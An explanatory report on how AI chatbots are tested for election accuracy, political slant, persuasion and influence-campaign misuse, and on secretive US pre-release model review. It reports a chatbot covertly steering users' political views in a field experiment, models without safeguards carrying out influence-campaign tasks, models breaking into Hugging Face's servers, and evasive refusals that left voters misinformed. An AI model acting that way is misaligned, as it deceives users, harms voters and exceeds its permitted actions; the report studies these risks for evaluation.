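A voter who relies on an outdated answer can lose their vote. In Arizona, election officials contact mail voters whose signatures don't seem to match, and the voters then have a few days to confirm that the ballot is theirs. Five of the six models in the June test gave the deadline as five business days after Election Day, which used to be the rule for elections with a federal office. For 2026 the law allows five calendar days. Election Day was Tuesday 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday 8 November. A voter who followed the models' answer could have waited until Tuesday 10 November and missed it.

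It makes no difference to the voter whether the chatbot repeated an old rule or invented one, but the distinction is useful to the developer. Better searching may fix outdated answers but probably won't stop a model from making things up. Because rules change, every entry in the answer key also needs a date. Arizona's change covers only the elections from 2024 to 2026, so the outdated answer may become correct again. After a new rule takes effect, a laboratory could ask each chatbot the same question every day and count the days until it answers correctly.

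Answers about rules still in court are harder to test, because even officials may not know which rule will apply on Election Day. Pennsylvania asks mail voters to write the date on the outer envelope. A court ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date alone can't disqualify an otherwise valid ballot, but every model in the June test gave the opposite answer in at least one language. De la Fuente and colleagues marked those answers as outdated, which is legally correct. However, a voter who believed the old rule would have dated the envelope carefully, and that ballot would have counted under either rule. The outdated answer puts at risk voters who had already left off the date and concluded that their vote was lost.

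If a higher court might still reverse a ruling, the best answer would give the current rule and its date, mention the case, and recommend whatever is safe under either outcome, which here means dating the envelope. The answer key shouldn't require answers to pick an outcome. A grader could accept any answer that includes the safe instruction and penalise one that presents the outcome as certain.

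### Measuring slant

When there is no answer key, a tester can use a paired-prompt test, giving the chatbot the same request from opposing sides. For example, the tester might ask for one speech in favour of stricter immigration rules and another in favour of looser ones. The grader then checks whether one speech is longer, better argued or more hedged, and whether the chatbot refused to write either one.

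The method also helps with cases that look like obvious bias. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a self-described liberal Democrat who wanted to stop a Republican candidate in June's election for mayor of Los Angeles asked Claude for strategic advice. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Because she had asked for strategy, the answer alone doesn't show a slant. A tester would need to know whether a conservative who wanted to stop Bass would have got equally direct advice.

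Comparing paired answers doesn't work for questions of fact. A chatbot that made equally good cases for and against the claim that the 2020 election was stolen would score as perfectly even-handed, even though half of what it wrote would be false. For claims like this, the tester has to check the answers against the record. In the June test, the six models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims in English and 89% in Spanish. They did best on well-known fraud stories, which journalists had already checked many times. Only Grok refuted a claim about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina.

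OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests for political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's October test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wordings that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of the company's models graded the answers for five faults, such as offering a political opinion of its own or covering only one side. Anthropic's November test used 1,350 pairs of requests, and Claude judged whether the two requests in each pair were treated equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, between GPT-5 at 89% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%. The two companies' results aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted needless refusals as bias and Anthropic scored them separately. Both are first-party tests, although Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions for others to use.

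An outside test in May 2026 had much worse results. Forum AI, a company that uses human experts as graders, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only because of bias or sources, and the combined figure doesn't show how many of those were biased. Forum AI didn't repeat either company's test, so its result can't confirm or refute their scores.

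The choice of questions can change a result even more. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers to real users, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, showed signs of political bias. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, the rate among political answers could be as high as 1%.

Graders disagree about slant more than about facts. In the 2024 test, bias produced the largest share of evenly split votes. Even for accuracy, the share of answers counted as bad rises from 51% to 63% if an objection from one expert, rather than a majority, is enough to fail an answer. A slant test should probably use graders from several political camps and publish how often they disagreed, though who may define neutrality is a political question. Answers can also depend on who is asking. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an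 MIT team studying this thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested the voting advice of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat. It built 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and gave them to the chatbots, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien explain in *Fact check* (2025). Each answer could then be compared with the party the profile was built for, which a good adviser would usually name. But the chatbots' first choice was the right-wing PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot chose those two more than 80% of the time, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). With equal numbers of profiles for, say, 15 parties, a perfect adviser would name those two about 13% of the time. The chatbots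 almost never recommended some other parties, such as the Christian Democrats, even for profiles that matched those parties' views exactly.

A left–right score could miss this. If the advice wrongly directs as many voters to the PVV as to GroenLinks-PvdA, the average slant is zero, even though the parties in between lose supporters in both directions. Finding out whether such advice changes how people vote requires experiments with voters.

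### When a chatbot refuses

The Dutch authority wants chatbots to refuse to give any voting advice, much as they refuse to help with improvised weapons. The interior ministry had no means of banning or regulating AI voting aids but had begun talks with the large chatbot companies, according to a February 2026 memo, Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026).

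The American experts in 2024 sometimes objected to evasive answers. Asked about voter fraud in Georgia, Claude replied that it had no definitive evidence either way and that reasonable people could disagree. The experts called this extremely harmful, because official reviews had upheld the 2020 result. A chatbot can decline to recommend a party and still answer factual questions. A Dutch voter who can't get a recommendation from a chatbot can still use StemWijzer or Kieskompas, two established questionnaires that match people with parties. But people who ask whether an election was fraudulent, or when registration closes, need a factual answer, and a refusal can leave them with a false belief or keep them from voting.

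The best answer to some factual questions is a partial refusal. In 2024 GPT-4 declined to list polling places and linked to official sites, while Gemini produced long lists of wrong addresses. But links need to come with some guidance. In February 2026 Google's search summaries for many election questions turned into bare lists of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the share of answers that recommended a state's election website fell from 55.6% to zero. States United reasonably counts this as a loss for voters, who had to work out which link to trust.

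Refusals can also make a chatbot look more accurate than it is. In the Washington Post's test, ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong congressional district least often, but only because they usually named none. Across all six chatbots, about 41% of the guides gave the right district, 11% the wrong one and 48% none. Publishing only the share of wrong answers favors chatbots that don't answer. Publishing only the share of right answers treats a missing district as equal to a wrong one, even though a wrong one sends the voter to the wrong race.

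In a slant test, the tester also has to count refusals separately for each side. A chatbot that refuses 5% of political requests may refuse both sides equally often, or it may refuse 10% of the requests from one side and none from the other.

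## Testing for political persuasion and influence campaigns

A tester can check a polling date against the official one, but can't check persuasion that way because the harm, if there is any, lies in what people come to believe. The text of a speech against a tax doesn't show whether it will change one reader's mind in ten or nobody's. Influence campaigns are coordinated attempts to sway the public while hiding who is behind them, and their harm lies in how many accounts act together. Five hundred posts about potholes are ordinary politics if 500 residents wrote them but not if one office abroad did, and nobody could tell which from a single post.

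### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion changes someone's mind by giving them reasons they can weigh. Deception gives them a false belief. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example through pressure, or through influence that would stop working if they noticed it. The three can overlap in practice, but testers need to distinguish them because elections consist largely of persuasion. A test that counted every changed mind as harm would also count leaflets and debates as harmful, whereas rules such as the EU's code of practice are aimed at manipulation.

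A truthful but one-sided argument is hard to classify as persuasion or deception. Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells a voter that burglaries rose in three towns under the present governor but omits that they fell across the state. David Rand, a senior author of two large studies of AI persuasion published in December 2025, warns that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission" (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). A tester could ask participants afterwards whether statewide burglaries rose or fell. The chatbot has deceived people if those who talked with it get this wrong more often than a control group, and has persuaded them if they get it right and still turn against the governor.

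People expect a campaign leaflet to be one-sided but a general assistant to be fair, so the same text from an assistant also misleads them about its purpose. A tester could measure this by telling half the participants in advance which side the chatbot is on. If the persuasive effect disappears in that group, it depended on hiding the chatbot's purpose, which is close to manipulation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they think the model is biased.

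### The two large studies of 2025

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest persuasion study and was partly the work of researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

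The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. These models are long out of date, but the study also tested what makes a model persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The study also used a second model, trained to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Testing a model only as released may therefore understate how persuasive someone could cheaply make it.

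The more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. Of the models' 466,769 claims, 81% were rated accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims made with that combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

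The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of true ones. A safeguard that blocked only false claims might therefore leave much of the persuasive effect in place.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in real elections, in a study that *Nature* published the same week. According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Waldron reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point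 scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier experiments. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, perhaps because fewer of them had firm opinions of the candidates.

Here too, the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained after a month, compared with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the British study.

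### Replications and a field experiment

Experiments published in 2026 mostly confirmed that chatbots persuade people who talk politics with them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. However, instructing the models to use facts didn't make all of them more persuasive, and it cut GPT-4.1's average effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A laboratory that gave every model the same persuasion prompt could therefore rank them wrongly.

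Researchers also disagree about whether conversation persuades people much more than a written message does. In the *Science* study, conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

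Chatbots are also more persuasive than expert debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI by 4.6 points more. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say, and might shrink considerably in spoken conversation.

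The most serious challenge to applying these results to elections comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, it began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, raising the subject only where it fitted naturally. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

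Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, those shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. In a hypothetical ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects would be 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation had an effect similar to that in the earlier experiments, on the same kind of people whose attitudes had barely shifted in ordinary use.

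The covert result may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, without training it to persuade, and told it to be discreet. It may also overstate this, because they chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to keep chatting.

### What a persuasion test costs

The size of a test depends mainly on the smallest effect it needs to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is

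*n* = 2*σ*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *d* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 2-point shift takes about 2,450 people per group. A 1-point difference between two models takes about 9,800 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number.

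Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary people £12 an hour to act as persuaders in their study of debaters. If test participants earn the same, a 20-minute session would cost £4 per person, so wages would come to about £20,000 for the first test and about £78,000 for the second. Comparing five models with one another would take 49,000 people and cost £196,000 in wages.

A test needs fewer people if it asks for their opinion before the conversation as well as after it. If the two ratings would have a correlation of 0.8 without any persuasion, the tester needs only 36% as many people (1 − 0.8²), or about 880 per group instead of 2,450. Measuring whether the effect lasts takes more people and more time. If 40% of a 2-point effect remains after a month, the tester must detect a 0.8-point effect, which takes about 15,300 people per group without the earlier rating, and more if some don't return.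 The month's wait would also use up almost half of the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

Simulated voters would cost almost nothing, but they are a doubtful substitute for real ones. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' endorsements of messages became more polarised when the models played left- or right-leaning users. A model that exaggerates partisanship could make real voters look harder or easier to persuade than they are. Simulated voters may still help a laboratory choose which prompts to test on people.

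### Testing for influence campaigns and impersonation

Tests for influence campaigns measure whether a model will help to run one, and how well. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes both kinds of test. In simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of such campaigns, including fake personas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94% of the time. On 600 single requests, half harmful and half legitimate, both models scored almost 100%. The gap suggests that the models handle an obviously harmful request better than a plan that unfolds over several messages.

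Even at 94%, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. A later test of Mythos 5.1 was inconclusive.

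Many steps in an influence campaign look harmless on their own. A novelist might ask a model for a letter to a newspaper in the voice of a retired nurse, and a foreign agent running forty fake nurse personas might ask for the same thing. Refusing all political persuasion would also stop legitimate campaigners. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the models agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts. With the developer's consent, a tester could run a harmless campaign about an invented town from 50 accounts, then report how many accounts the developer caught and how many posts they had produced by then.

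Impersonation needs its own test because one convincing deepfake can do harm without a network of accounts. A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or audio clip that shows a real person saying or doing something they never did. A tester could ask the model for realistic deepfakes of candidates and for obvious cartoons of them, since a model that refuses both would block satire.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Developers can attach provenance markers, which record that AI made a file. OpenAI acknowledges in *Election information and safeguards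 in 2026* that these markers aren't a complete solution. They don't help with files from models that don't add them.

### What observers saw in the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. Ahmed describes an effort to place almost 100 of these articles in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, some of which published them. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. According to Meduza, the campaign included fake celebrities who urged Americans not to vote for Democrats (*deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats*, 2026).

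Chatbots can also repeat fakes made by someone else. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. A test that only asked those tools to make a fake would have missed this failure.

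AI also became common in political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, counted 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. The project thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

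Developers' threat reports are good evidence that people have attempted influence campaigns with AI models, and of how they did so. The reports reveal little about how common such attempts are, because a company can report only what it detects on its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers influence operations among other misuse, describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical. A campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in any developer's report.

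Even knowing which tool a group uses doesn't establish its target. Three weeks before the vote, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that foreign adversaries had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda campaigns, but that it wasn't clear whether they were using these tools against the midterms. Outsiders may also have had less information than before. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners.

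None of these reports can show how many votes changed. The number of fake articles or the price of an advertisement measures effort. View counts are closer to a measure of influence, but some viewers don't believe what they see, and others have already decided how to vote. If Talarico had lost two points in the polls after the video, other events that week could have caused it. To estimate the video's effect, researchers would need a comparable group of voters who hadn't seen it, preferably chosen at random. The video's makers had no reason to set up such a group.

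### From a laboratory effect to an election result

In the American part of the *Nature* study, about one in 25 participants reported a changed voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In a state with 5 million registered voters, that proportion would be 200,000 people, enough to decide most elections. This calculation assumes that every voter has the conversation and pays attention to it, that the effect lasts until Election Day, that no other message cancels it, and that the people it persuades actually vote.

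*Exposure.* Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter an argument about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to the home page, and the share reached 60% by the end. They also cite Anthropic's finding that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and that 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A small share of conversations can still include many voters. In a survey reported by Xinhua, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. If 5% of the state's voters (a guess) discuss the election with a chatbot that favours one candidate, the figure of 200,000 falls to 10,000.

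People in the *Science* study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average, so political conversations can hold people's interest once they begin. The covert arguments in the field experiment were much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Among people who encountered them, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. At that rate, an estimate of 10,000 would fall to 2,000.

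*Persistence.* The one-fifth figure already includes some fading, because many participants answered the final survey days or weeks after the chatbot had raised the subject. Applying the one-month losses from the 2025 studies as well would be double counting. Timing probably matters a lot. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the day before the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. This wasn't a randomised comparison, but it suggests that persuasion is more dangerous just before an election than months earlier.

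Voters also hear counter-messages from the other side, which can use the same models. Two equally persuasive campaigns with equal reach would roughly cancel each other out, but Lin and colleagues' two American chatbots weren't equally persuasive. A company that steered its own chatbot would face no opponent inside the conversation, but outsiders could discover the steering by sending the same questions every day and comparing the answers. Users may notice too. In the field experiment, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. If opposing messages cancel half the effect, 1,000 changed intentions remain.

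At 60% turnout, those 1,000 people cast 600 votes. If all 600 votes would otherwise have gone to the opponent, the margin changes by 1,200, which could decide a very close race but few others. This estimate is rough, and if exposure were 50% instead of 5%, the margin would change by 12,000.

Measuring only attitudes also leaves out people who already support a candidate and wouldn't otherwise have voted. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The models and prompts that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, so a laboratory that measured only attitudes could give a low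 score to a model that is good at getting supporters to act.

Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and the evidence on whether chatbots can mobilise people is mixed. Vargiu and Nai report that the chatbots in the *Nature* study were better at winning over opponents than at mobilising supporters. American voter files record who voted, though not for whom, so with participants' consent a tester could measure the effect on turnout directly. The tester would have to encourage supporters of both sides equally, and many voters would probably still object if a government laboratory ran such an experiment during a real election.

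## Government as the tester, and its independence from politics

Governments have the most to offer as testers of cyber capability, but they have the worst conflict of interest over elections. A voter might be glad to have a government laboratory check whether a model can break into a power company, yet object to the same laboratory running persuasion experiments during a campaign.

### Testing by agreement

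CAISI can't make developers hand over their models, so it depends on agreements with five of them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The other three developers signed in May 2026.

According to NIST, the agreements cover research as well as testing before and after release, and staff can do the work in classified environments. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, which a capability test usually needs. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government that CAISI convenes. A developer that signs with CAISI may therefore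 have defence or intelligence staff testing its model too.

NIST reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 without listing the models or results, so the figure is evidence that testing is taking place but not that it is thorough. One stated purpose of the agreements is "driving voluntary product improvements". The public benefits if a developer fixes a fault before release, but this arrangement also makes CAISI partly an adviser to the companies it tests, which gives it an incentive to find that its advice worked.

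### Executive Order 14409

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. An early draft would have required a 90-day review before release. The Next Web reports that President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". On 2 June he signed a narrower version that makes the review voluntary.

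Section 3 deals with testing. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a law firm's summary, explains who does what. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. The Treasury Secretary and the directors of two agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own secret networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian ones. They have to consult NIST's director, among others.
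2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model before the public does.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists both place the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. News reports often describe them as the last 30 days before public release. Thirty days is generous compared with the ten business days METR had for Mythos 5.1, but it may seem long to developers that release new models every few weeks or months.

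Nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the text quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing the government, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that nobody had used that authority to control access to an AI model before. Mythos 5 was at first restored only to partners chosen by government agencies, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

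The Center for American Progress calls the administration's measures, taken together, a de facto licensing regime. That description is too strong for the order alone, because a developer could decline a review without breaking any rule. But a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might not feel free to decline.

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if its developer doesn't take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The criteria are classified, so outsiders can't judge them.

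### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to write the voluntary framework that governs these reviews, and on 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline. The official didn't immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The next day the White House briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

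Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders wouldn't learn the criteria for evaluating models or the names of the trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Small companies that don't know the rules can't prepare for a review as their larger competitors can.

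Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It requested the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. Its main argument for speed was that new models keep passing through the review, so disclosure after a year would come too late for anyone to influence the decisions it described. It also compared the government with the industry, noting that OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed investigations within about six weeks after OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

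The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. That month the two sides reached an agreement about the documents, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which gives away a little:

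- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Seven pages could set out a procedure, but probably not a full testing method.
- For the legal authority, the government points to a draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May.
- The other 28 records are 46 pages of correspondence with AI companies, nearly all emails, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They begin on 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework.

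The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the office, which suggests that developers nominate their own customers and officials approve them. If so, a hospital that buys from a different developer might have no way to get on the list.

The government is withholding the framework partly under a legal exemption for classified national security information. But in August, a White House official had reportedly described the framework as unclassified, adding that this didn't mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. The official may have been wrong, only some of the text may be classified, or somebody may have classified it later, which US rules allow under certain conditions. A judge could ask the government which explanation is correct. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds.

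### CAISI's public reports and the British tests

In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the models and how much the public sees. A letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026) expressed concern about the reported pause. It also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers.

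The pause can't have covered everything for long, because CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. But Kimi K3 is Chinese, like the other models in CAISI's published 2026 evaluations. This may have an innocent explanation, since CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, whereas its tests of unreleased American models involve trade secrets. Even so, the most detailed government evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability came from Britain.

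British access has become less secure, too. In September the White House reportedly asked developers to let US agencies finish testing before UK AISI started. The request goes further than the order, but it is consistent with Protect Democracy's reading of the 30 days as exclusive access for the US government. Axios had noted in August that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

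The United States has a reasonable argument for testing models first. A new model may find flaws in American networks, and each extra tester given a version without safeguards adds to the risk of a leak or an accident. But if a developer allows 30 days for government testing and US agencies use all of them, Britain can test only after release. If both countries test in parallel, each gets the full 30 days and can catch the other's mistakes.

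### The case for a government tester

The argument for having a government do the testing is that it knows things about attacks that private testers don't, doesn't profit from the result, and can get access to the models. If all three premises hold, no private laboratory could do the job as well.

The premise about knowledge is most convincing for cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies know how foreign states break into networks and which flaws they use, and a tester who knows this can build more realistic tests. A classified benchmark is also unlikely to leak into training data. But testers can use secret knowledge and still publish their results. For the Zero Energy cyber range, Britain's cyber defence agency checked the design and UK AISI published a technical report. The premise fails for most questions about elections because the answers are public. Counties, for example, post polling hours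 on their websites. Foreign influence campaigns are the exception, since intelligence agencies may know who is behind a network of fake accounts when nobody else does.

Government testers don't depend on developers for income, so they have no profit motive, but they have other motives. The same administration that tests American models wants them to beat Chinese ones, and the order combines security with American leadership in AI. Some of the agencies are also customers. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. In ISO/IEC's terms, an agency that tests a model it wants to use is a second party.

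Second parties can be demanding testers because they suffer if the product fails, but their interests differ from the public's. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws is both a danger and a tool for it. During the 30 days, the agency could learn of flaws in software that hospitals and banks use. The order also created a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate the repair of such flaws. This should help, but the index of withheld records lists no records on the terms for taking part.

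The order gives American agencies no right of access to models. CAISI got its models by agreement, as METR and other private testers have. But the government also has the leverage the Commerce Department showed in June, so a developer will presumably answer its request faster than one from a non-profit. However, this leverage works because developers fear what officials might do next, and officials can use it for purposes unrelated to safety. A law could give access to whichever laboratory does the testing, public or private, without letting the tester also threaten the developer's business.

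A government tester therefore makes good sense for the classified part of cyber testing. The same premises give much less reason to keep the rules and results secret, or to assign several of the roles to one agency.

### Who sets the threshold, and who applies it

Under the order, the NSA's director helps to set the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that outsiders have no means of catching a mistake. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 and a new model scores 57. If the director wants early access to the model, the threshold could be lowered to 55, and to outsiders this would look the same as applying the rule. Officials could also raise the threshold to let a favoured company release its model quickly.

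The NSA could reduce this suspicion without revealing the benchmark or the threshold. Before each test, it could publish a hash of both, combined with a long random string so that nobody could find the threshold by trying every possible value. An inspector with a security clearance could later confirm that the threshold hadn't changed, but would still have to judge whether 60 was a sensible choice.

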